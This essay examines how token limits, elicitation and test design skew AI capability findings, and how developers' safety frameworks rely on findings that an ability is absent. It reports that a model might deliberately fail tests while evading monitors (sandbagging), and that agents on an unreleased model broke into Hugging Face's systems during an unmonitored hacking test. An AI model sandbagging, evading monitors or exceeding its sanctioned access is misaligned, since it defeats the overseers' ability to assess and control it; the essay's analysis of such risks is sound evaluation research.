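Current models often solve hard problems by writing out their working at length, running programs and revising their answers, and a limit on tokens can stop them before they finish. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on 12 to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right.

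| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Many academic fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
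| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, look small mainly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports elsewhere that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on them by about 25 percent. By contrast, HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, so a shortage of tokens was not limiting the models' scores. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

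One way to check a budget is to see whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. If y(B) is the score with budget B, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log10(2)

The growth rate, g, estimates how many points a tenfold increase in the token budget would add if the score kept rising at the same pace. For example, a score that rises from 40 to 43 percent when the budget doubles gives g = 10. The researchers call growth weak when g is below 1. By that standard, all ten models they checked on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a low score on such a test reflects the budget as well as the model's ability.

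A flat curve is harder to interpret. The performance of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated network, had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had completed most of the attack by then, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability. But Sonnet 4.5 might have got further with different tools, and testing it with more tokens alone could not show whether it would.

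According to AISI, the computing a model needs for a task rises in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so fixed token limits affect long tasks most. AISI and Irregular also both found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit may underestimate each generation by more than the last. AISI still stops its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. This approach is sensible for measuring a trend, but failing such a test is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

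### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a paper reporting that AI models lacked an ability, and newspapers covered it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. The researchers made each puzzle gradually larger and had the models try each size 25 times. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

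The most disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

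M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. The answer doubles in length with each extra disc, but the player can work out every move from a simple rule, so this is not the combinatorial explosion that worried Lighthill.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the longest answers could not fit within the models' output limits. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Lawsen also pointed out that very small error rates add up, and the last column shows this for a model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

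| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, enough for the list of moves for 12 discs but not for 13. Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles, and they removed everything above 12 discs from a revised version of their paper. But the models had started to fail at 7 or 8 discs, far below the limit. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That would explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move, and with 8 discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

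The models seem to have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, so a small, steady error rate doesn't explain the pattern either. If the rate were steady and half of all attempts went wrong by move 40, the model would get about 1.7 percent of moves wrong. It would then solve the 5-disc puzzle only about 58 percent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size.

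The critics had a stronger case on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included these impossible puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. They removed the puzzles from the revised version, explaining that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem. They also replied that the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

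Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable percentages. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. This is fair, but it also means that the moves were never hard for these models to obtain.

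### Later tests of the collapse

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each size. They asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around 8 discs. Two models working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly. Answer length was therefore not the main problem.

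The River Crossing results were very different. Gemini had little trouble with the solvable puzzles when the boat held two, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Apple's result for this puzzle therefore reflected both impossible tasks and a weakness that another model from the same year did not share.

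Raju and Netrapalli looked for a better explanation of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They gave three models an explicit rule for finding each move, numbered the discs at random so that the models could not use memorised solutions, and asked for longer and longer runs of moves. Accuracy collapsed again, closely following a formula in which small errors inside the model build up as the text gets longer, until they cause a wrong token. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the failures came from these accumulated errors rather than an inability to reason. The formula has two adjustable numbers, so a good fit cannot prove that this is the mechanism, but the formula also fitted most of their other tasks, such as reversing a list.

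If slips are the problem, checking each move should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning first, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs. That takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request asked for a single move and included the general strategy and the current position. The software threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one move was three votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right move with probability

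1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.998 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about 8 times in a billion, so the chance of a flawless solution is about 99 percent. Meyerson and colleagues' system made no errors. The experiment shows that a system built around a small model could solve a much larger puzzle, but not that the model could have planned the solution, because people had supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

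The weakness remained in 2026. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 for the next term of a hidden logical formula, given all the earlier terms and 32 examples. With 15 earlier terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 10 times out of 10 and Opus 4.8 was right 6 times. With 127 earlier terms, each was right 3 times out of 100. When the models could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 50 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 49. Running the code seems to have been essential, because smaller models fell back to guessing when the researchers turned off code execution, even with a successful program still available to them.

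Shojaee and colleagues were therefore right that reasoning models could not reliably carry out long, exact calculations by writing down every step, a point their critics tended to dismiss. Much newer models have a similar weakness. But "fundamental barriers" is a claim about the limits of a method, and these results were not enough to support it. Running code or voting on each move prevented the collapse on the same or similar tasks. Forbidding tools makes sense when studying what a model does unaided, but much less sense when assessing what it could do for its users, including malicious ones, because they will have tools.

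### Cut-off answers and wrong answer keys

Output limits still spoil tests. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) is a set of simulated environments for testing whether AI systems can make scientific discoveries. One of the models tested could write at most 16,384 tokens at a time, which cut off 27 percent of its decisions. At least 83 percent of its failures ended in a definite wrong answer, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate mistakes in reasoning from the effects of the limit. The model also succeeded in only 27 of 252 attempts at tasks that needed a long memory. Until someone repeats the test with a higher limit, this low score could be partly due to the limit rather than to poor memory.

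If a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent and appears to make mistakes. Deciding which answers are wrong can be difficult. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, pointed out that many disagreements between the people who label language tests are matters of judgement. If the key adopts the majority's opinion, a careful person who disagrees will also lose marks.

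### Old models and perfect humans

Bowman's paper is mainly about unsound conclusions drawn from sound tests. It collects examples from language research of *underclaiming*, which means describing AI systems as less able than the evidence shows. In 2017 Jia and Liang found that adding a misleading sentence to a passage caused the best reading-comprehension programs to give wrong answers. The best program scored 39 out of 100 on their harder test. By 2019 a newer program scored 69, halving the errors. A prominent 2020 paper still cited the original result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

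Bowman also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. Five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018, and none examined a model released after summer 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96 percent. Most of the ten teams could probably have run the newer model with very little extra work.

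The problem has since grown. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the language models evaluated in papers published since 2022 with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year. Roughly half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21 percent of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on.

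The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers did not give the dates of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate those dates. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, but those papers may have been more careful than average in other ways. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a better model.

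*CheeseBench* (2026) turns laboratory experiments on rodents into tests for language models. In one test, a maze with several arms, the model has to keep track of where it has already been. The best freely downloadable model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, which might have suggested a basic flaw in how language models work. Another group then tried stronger models, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. But the stronger models did not do better on every test. On another, a downloadable model succeeded 95 percent of the time and most of the leading models only 10 to 40 percent, perhaps because they were slow to act and each trial allowed only 50 steps.

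Some researchers build a test entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the total score means little. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand will score zero on a test made up of its mistakes, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman notes that the same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person scored zero. Papers that cite such scores often don't mention how the researchers chose the questions.

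Comparing a model with people is useful only if testers measure what people actually do. Hardly anyone could write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and in ALPAC's experiment the published human translation reversed the meaning of a sentence that one program translated correctly. A tester who wants to know whether a model could replace a competent burglar should compare it with competent burglars, who also make mistakes.

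### Scores that are too high

A test can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, most simply when the answers were in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 papers, which suggests the 2025 questions were easier, but the models did worse. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so the models may have seen more of them. Researchers can also leak answers themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million benchmark samples within a year.

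A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of many of the tasks behind its time horizons. A company could use these to write similar tasks for training. The post shows that this was possible, but not how much any company gained from it.

Models may also do best on the tasks that are easiest to mark. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, another forum post, describes a common view that AI agents are strongest at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author looked for measurable features of tasks that would explain this and found little or no support for any hypothesis, though the data may have been too limited. The view fits evidence that benchmark scores rise faster than success at real work, but nobody has yet explained which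 features of a task matter most.

Testers sometimes help a model by accident, as when the faulty router in AISI's Zero Energy network let the models skip part of the attack. Help can also be deliberate but unrealistic. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, letting models answer again after their first attempt raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. A student asking a hard question cannot provide that feedback, so the higher figure overstates how useful the model would be to them, although a hacker can usually find out at once whether an attempt has worked.

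The researchers also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On the medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient who read only the last answer would have missed the better one.

Errors in analysis can also raise scores. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons. Correcting it lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which equals about six weeks of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 4.3 months. This effect was small compared with that of elicitation, which nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

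Elicitation can produce a score that is too high. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 59 percent by luck, and testers who report that score will overstate the model's capability by about 9 points. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the models that wrote scaffolds could check their work on only 5 percent of the tasks, and scores on the full set differed from those on the sample by only about 2 points on average, so most of the improvement was real.

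## Findings of absence in decisions to release AI models

The largest AI developers tie many of their safeguards to *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. If a company finds that a model is below a threshold, it can release the model without those safeguards. This can save a lot of money and time, so the company has a reason to accept weak evidence that an ability is missing.

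### Thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and defines two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
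| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

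Before releasing a new leading model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it. For each test, OpenAI sets an *indicative threshold* in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. If the model scores below the threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, may conclude that the ability is absent and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.

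A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold usually needs protection against misuse before release, and tighter security during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release it. A model below High needs none of these extra measures, though OpenAI's ordinary safety measures still apply. One finding of absence can also cover many models, because if a model was below High, OpenAI does not normally require extra measures for versions it makes by compressing or further training that model.

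Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines *critical capability levels* at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Early-warning tests are part of a broader assessment, which ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. This is sensible when nobody can measure precisely how close a model is to that level. In April 2026, the company added "tracked" capability levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

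Anthropic used to tie each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of required safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies mainly on Risk Reports, the company's written arguments about the danger from its models. It also provides for outside reviews of these reports. Anthropic still has thresholds, but a model's position relative to them is now only part of the argument.

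The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two thresholds redefined since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" is therefore incomplete without the policy version.

### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An *inability argument* is the argument that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. In 2024 AI developers relied mainly on inability arguments, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024).

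Two other works of that year explain how to build one. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set a high standard. The model must be too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction. Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to hacking, starting from ways an attacker could use a model and deriving test tasks from them. When a company is deciding whether to release a model, the argument goes roughly as follows:

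1. The model failed a set of *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real harm.
2. The proxy tasks are easier than the real harm, so a model that fails them could not cause it.
3. The testers brought out the model's abilities as well as a misuser would.
4. Better tools or further training will not close the gap while people are using the model.
5. The model therefore does not need stronger safeguards.

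A model might fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing. However, OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, and found in other tests that it respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. More generally, Clymer and colleagues suggest counting a failure only if the model still fails after training on the task, for example with human demonstrations. That should expose most pretence when demonstrations are plentiful. It is less convincing for a new kind of attack that nobody has demonstrated, and it assumes that the training reliably brings out hidden ability, which testers would have to show separately. Another option, from OpenAI's framework, is to replace the suspect score with a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do, though someone still has to choose that estimate.

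Whether the proxy tasks are easier than the real harm depends on who is helping the model. A model that cannot complete an attack alone may still do nine of the ten steps for a criminal who can do the other one. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers of a simulated industrial network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Testers can address this by testing each step separately, helping the model past the others, and treating success at any difficult step as a warning. OpenAI's biology tests partly do this by covering five stages of creating a threat.

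But nobody can write a proxy task for a route they haven't thought of. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this by adding a premise that the testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as users and the AI system itself. This premise was easier to believe when models were weaker than the experts testing them.

Choosing a proxy also involves a trade-off. Failure on a very easy task is strong evidence of inability, but harmless models will soon pass it. The company then can't use the test to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one, and needs slower and more expensive evidence.

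The premise about elicitation compares a small team, which may have only weeks, with everyone who will use the model afterwards. Testers also make simple mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities (Anthropic 2026). OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities.

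Developers can reply that they have advantages over most misusers. They can test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best software available, while a criminal who uses the public version must get past its refusals. This is a good reply as long as the model stays on the company's servers. OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects people to have. For example, it would train a model further as part of testing before releasing its *weights*, the numbers that define it. A thief who copied the weights could do that training too. OpenAI also does not require its High standard of security for a model it has found to be below High, so a mistaken finding could make the theft easier.

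Tools and training also improve after the test. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company conceded that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict margins with confidence. New models can also use up a margin quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. Anyone who had relied on GPT-5's low score to plan for the next model would have badly underestimated it, though the scores do not show that GPT-5 itself improved.

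The best defence is to make a narrower claim. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the model remain incapable during a stated period of use, and OpenAI reassesses a model when it allows customers to train it further or releases its weights. This approach works if the company can restrict or withdraw the model after a bad result. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw them, so the model has to remain incapable for as long as anyone keeps a copy. That is not a safe assumption for a model close to a threshold.

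The conclusion depends on all four premises being true, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. If each had a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only 81 percent. The remaining 19 percent is the chance that at least one premise is false. The chance that the model is dangerous may be different, since a model may be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is faulty. A company still has to decide how much doubt it can accept, because the argument doesn't establish an acceptable level.

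*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments, but would have to argue that safeguards prevented harm once models crossed dangerous thresholds. Anthropic had largely made this shift by August 2026. The section on misaligned models in its Risk Report makes eight main claims, and only the first, that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", is about what they cannot do. Most of the others are about how the models behave and how well the company would catch or contain harmful behaviour.

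### Decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed release under the weaker ASL-2 standard only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model close to one needed the stronger safeguards even if it had not crossed it. Anthropic's earlier plans for ASL-3 safeguards included filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

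The rule required Anthropic to prove that a model lacked the ability, by showing a margin as well as a low score. This was a good rule for a threshold where one mistake could be catastrophic and the safeguards, mostly filters for a narrow range of subjects, would inconvenience few users.

Anthropic handled a different doubt less strictly in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. METR reviewed it and found much of the evidence weak but agreed with the conclusion, which suggests that publishing the report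 was a useful precaution.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, fix the shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It dropped the commitment to pause. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

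The change fits the evidence about testing in one respect, since it makes little sense for everything to depend on a threshold if nobody can say confidently whether a model is above or below it. But the old policy attached a definite consequence to an uncertain result, as the release of Opus 4 showed. A company that can weigh everything together in a report can more easily persuade itself to release a model, so the outside reviews now matter more.

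OpenAI also began to take precautions before it knew whether a model had reached a given capability level. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements.

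OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other assessments, led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

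Showing that an ability is present is much easier than showing that it is absent. Astra found two previously unknown flaws in real software, which shows that it could find such flaws, however many times it failed elsewhere. The exact rating still required judgment, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems and its public examples cover only a few. The UK AI Security Institute's later results on its hardened network support the rating.

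OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming the rating. It argued that the safeguards were good enough instead of making an inability argument, since it had just found that the ability was there. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other layers of protection were meant to catch what it did not refuse. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

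Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the planned changes on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning. OpenAI had paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but it continued other work under stricter controls. It could fairly say that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. But if a halt requires confirmation, a company can keep developing a model during the weeks when it knows least about how dangerous the model is.

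### What a mistake costs

Let p be the remaining probability that a model has a dangerous ability, L the expected loss if it does and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the benefits that users lose. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when

pL > C

Suppose that p = 0.04, L = $1,000 million and C = $20 million. Then pL = $40 million, which is twice the cost of the safeguards, so the company should use them even though there is a 96 percent chance that the model lacks the ability.

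The break-even probability is C/L, or 2 percent. If the ability had a 30 percent chance of being present and the model then failed a test with a sensitivity of 90 percent, there is still a 4 percent chance that the model has it. To get below 2 percent from the same starting point, the test would need a sensitivity above 95 percent. To demonstrate that sensitivity with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to see 62 capable models in a row pass the test. Tests alone can therefore rarely justify going without cheap safeguards when the possible loss is large.

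The answer is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If the safeguards prevent only a fraction e of the loss, the condition becomes epL > C, and in this example they have to prevent more than half of it. L is also the average loss if the ability is present, not the worst case. If a successful attack caused a loss of 1,000, and a capable model had only a one in ten chance of leading to one, L would be 100 and pL only 4, so the safeguards would cost five times what they saved. Two careful companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions because they disagreed about L, for which there is very little data.

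A company also bears only part of the loss. If it expected to pay a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss would be 10, and it would save money by leaving out safeguards worth 40 to everyone together. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company set the acceptable probability, even if the company runs the tests.

A mistaken finding of absence in 1966 or 1973 could set back research, but nobody relied on it for protection, and other countries and companies could eventually show that the reviewers were wrong. When a company wrongly decides that a model is harmless, people who had no part in the decision may be hurt before anyone notices the mistake.

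OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2026. During a hacking test, agents running on an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or test that used tools. The underestimate seems to have been an assumption rather than a formal finding of absence, but it had the same effect. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

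### The case against treating every doubt as an ability

A company could avoid such mistakes by assuming that every model has every ability the company has not ruled out, but it can never reduce p to zero. With the same L and C but p = 0.01, the safeguards would cost twice as much as the harm they prevented. A company that used them anyway, for dozens of abilities and every new model, would spend a great deal of money and effort that could have gone towards more likely dangers.

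The safeguards already have substantial drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. It also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, which can leave them less well defended against attackers.

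Delaying a release has drawbacks too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, clearly sees a downside to waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) also expects AI to bring incredible benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty.

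A company's safeguards prevent less harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, because a criminal can use that model instead. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements in this situation, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Without the last condition, each company could cite the other's weaker protection as a reason to weaken its own.

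Better testing often costs less than permanent precautions. In the example with p = 0.04, suppose the company can run a second test that also has a sensitivity of 90 percent, never gives a false alarm, and misses the ability independently of the first test. The second test has a 3.6 percent chance of finding the ability, in which case the company pays $20 million for safeguards. It has a 0.4 percent chance of missing an ability that is present, which would cost $1 billion. The expected cost is therefore $4.72 million, compared with $20 million for using the safeguards without further testing, so the second test is worth up to about $15 million.

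That is a good argument for more testing, but it depends heavily on the two tests having different weaknesses. The calculation also counts only money, and a regulator might reasonably refuse a 0.4 percent chance of a disaster even when accepting it costs less on average. The company can keep the safeguards while it runs the second test, so it does not have to decide straight away whether to remove them.

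### What a finding of absence should state

OpenAI already promises to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, its evaluations of each tracked ability, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive information. It can shorten or remove parts to protect safety or trade secrets. This is a reasonable start, but someone who read all of it could still not know how likely the tests were to miss an ability, or when the result would be out of date.

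A usable finding should contain at least five pieces of information. The example is an imaginary model that failed a set of hacking tests.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The task, the permitted help and the version of the threshold | Without human help, the model cannot take control of a small, well-protected company network |
| Elicitation effort | Model version, tools, training, budget and number of attempts, and whether scores were still rising | A version that does not refuse, trained on 200 examples. One attempt on each of 40 networks, with 100 million tokens each. Scores had levelled off |
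| Sensitivity | How often the test detects the ability in systems known to have it | All five capable models passed, so sensitivity could be as low as 55 percent |
| Margin | The distance between the best result and the dangerous level | The best attempt completed 12 of 30 steps |
| Expiry date | A date, and the events that would end the finding sooner | Six months, or earlier if a much better tool appears or the company releases the weights |

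The row on sensitivity shows that the forty failures are only weak evidence that the ability is absent. If the ability had a 30 percent chance of being present before the test, the chance afterwards could still be as high as 16 percent. With L = 1,000, the expected loss would then be about 160, so this finding could not justify leaving out safeguards that cost 20, though it might justify leaving out safeguards that cost 200.

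If companies worry that such details would help attackers or let rivals copy their tests, they could publish the number of attempts, the sensitivity and the expiry date without describing any tasks, and show the rest to an outside reviewer. If testers have no capable model to measure sensitivity on, the company should write "unknown" in that row and assume low sensitivity when it decides on safeguards.

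## How findings of absence affect safety research

Researchers and funding bodies also rely on findings of absence, often more loosely than companies do, when they decide which dangers to study. A student who reads that language models cannot reason may conclude that research on the dangers of models with that ability is not urgent.

Bowman turns this worry into an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

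1. Researchers often describe AI systems as weaker than they are.
2. People who trust these descriptions underestimate the harm that AI can do now and will be able to do later.
3. Work on preventing that harm therefore starts late or gets too little support.
4. Meanwhile, people who use the systems can see that they work, and stop trusting the researchers.
5. They then ignore the researchers' accurate warnings too.

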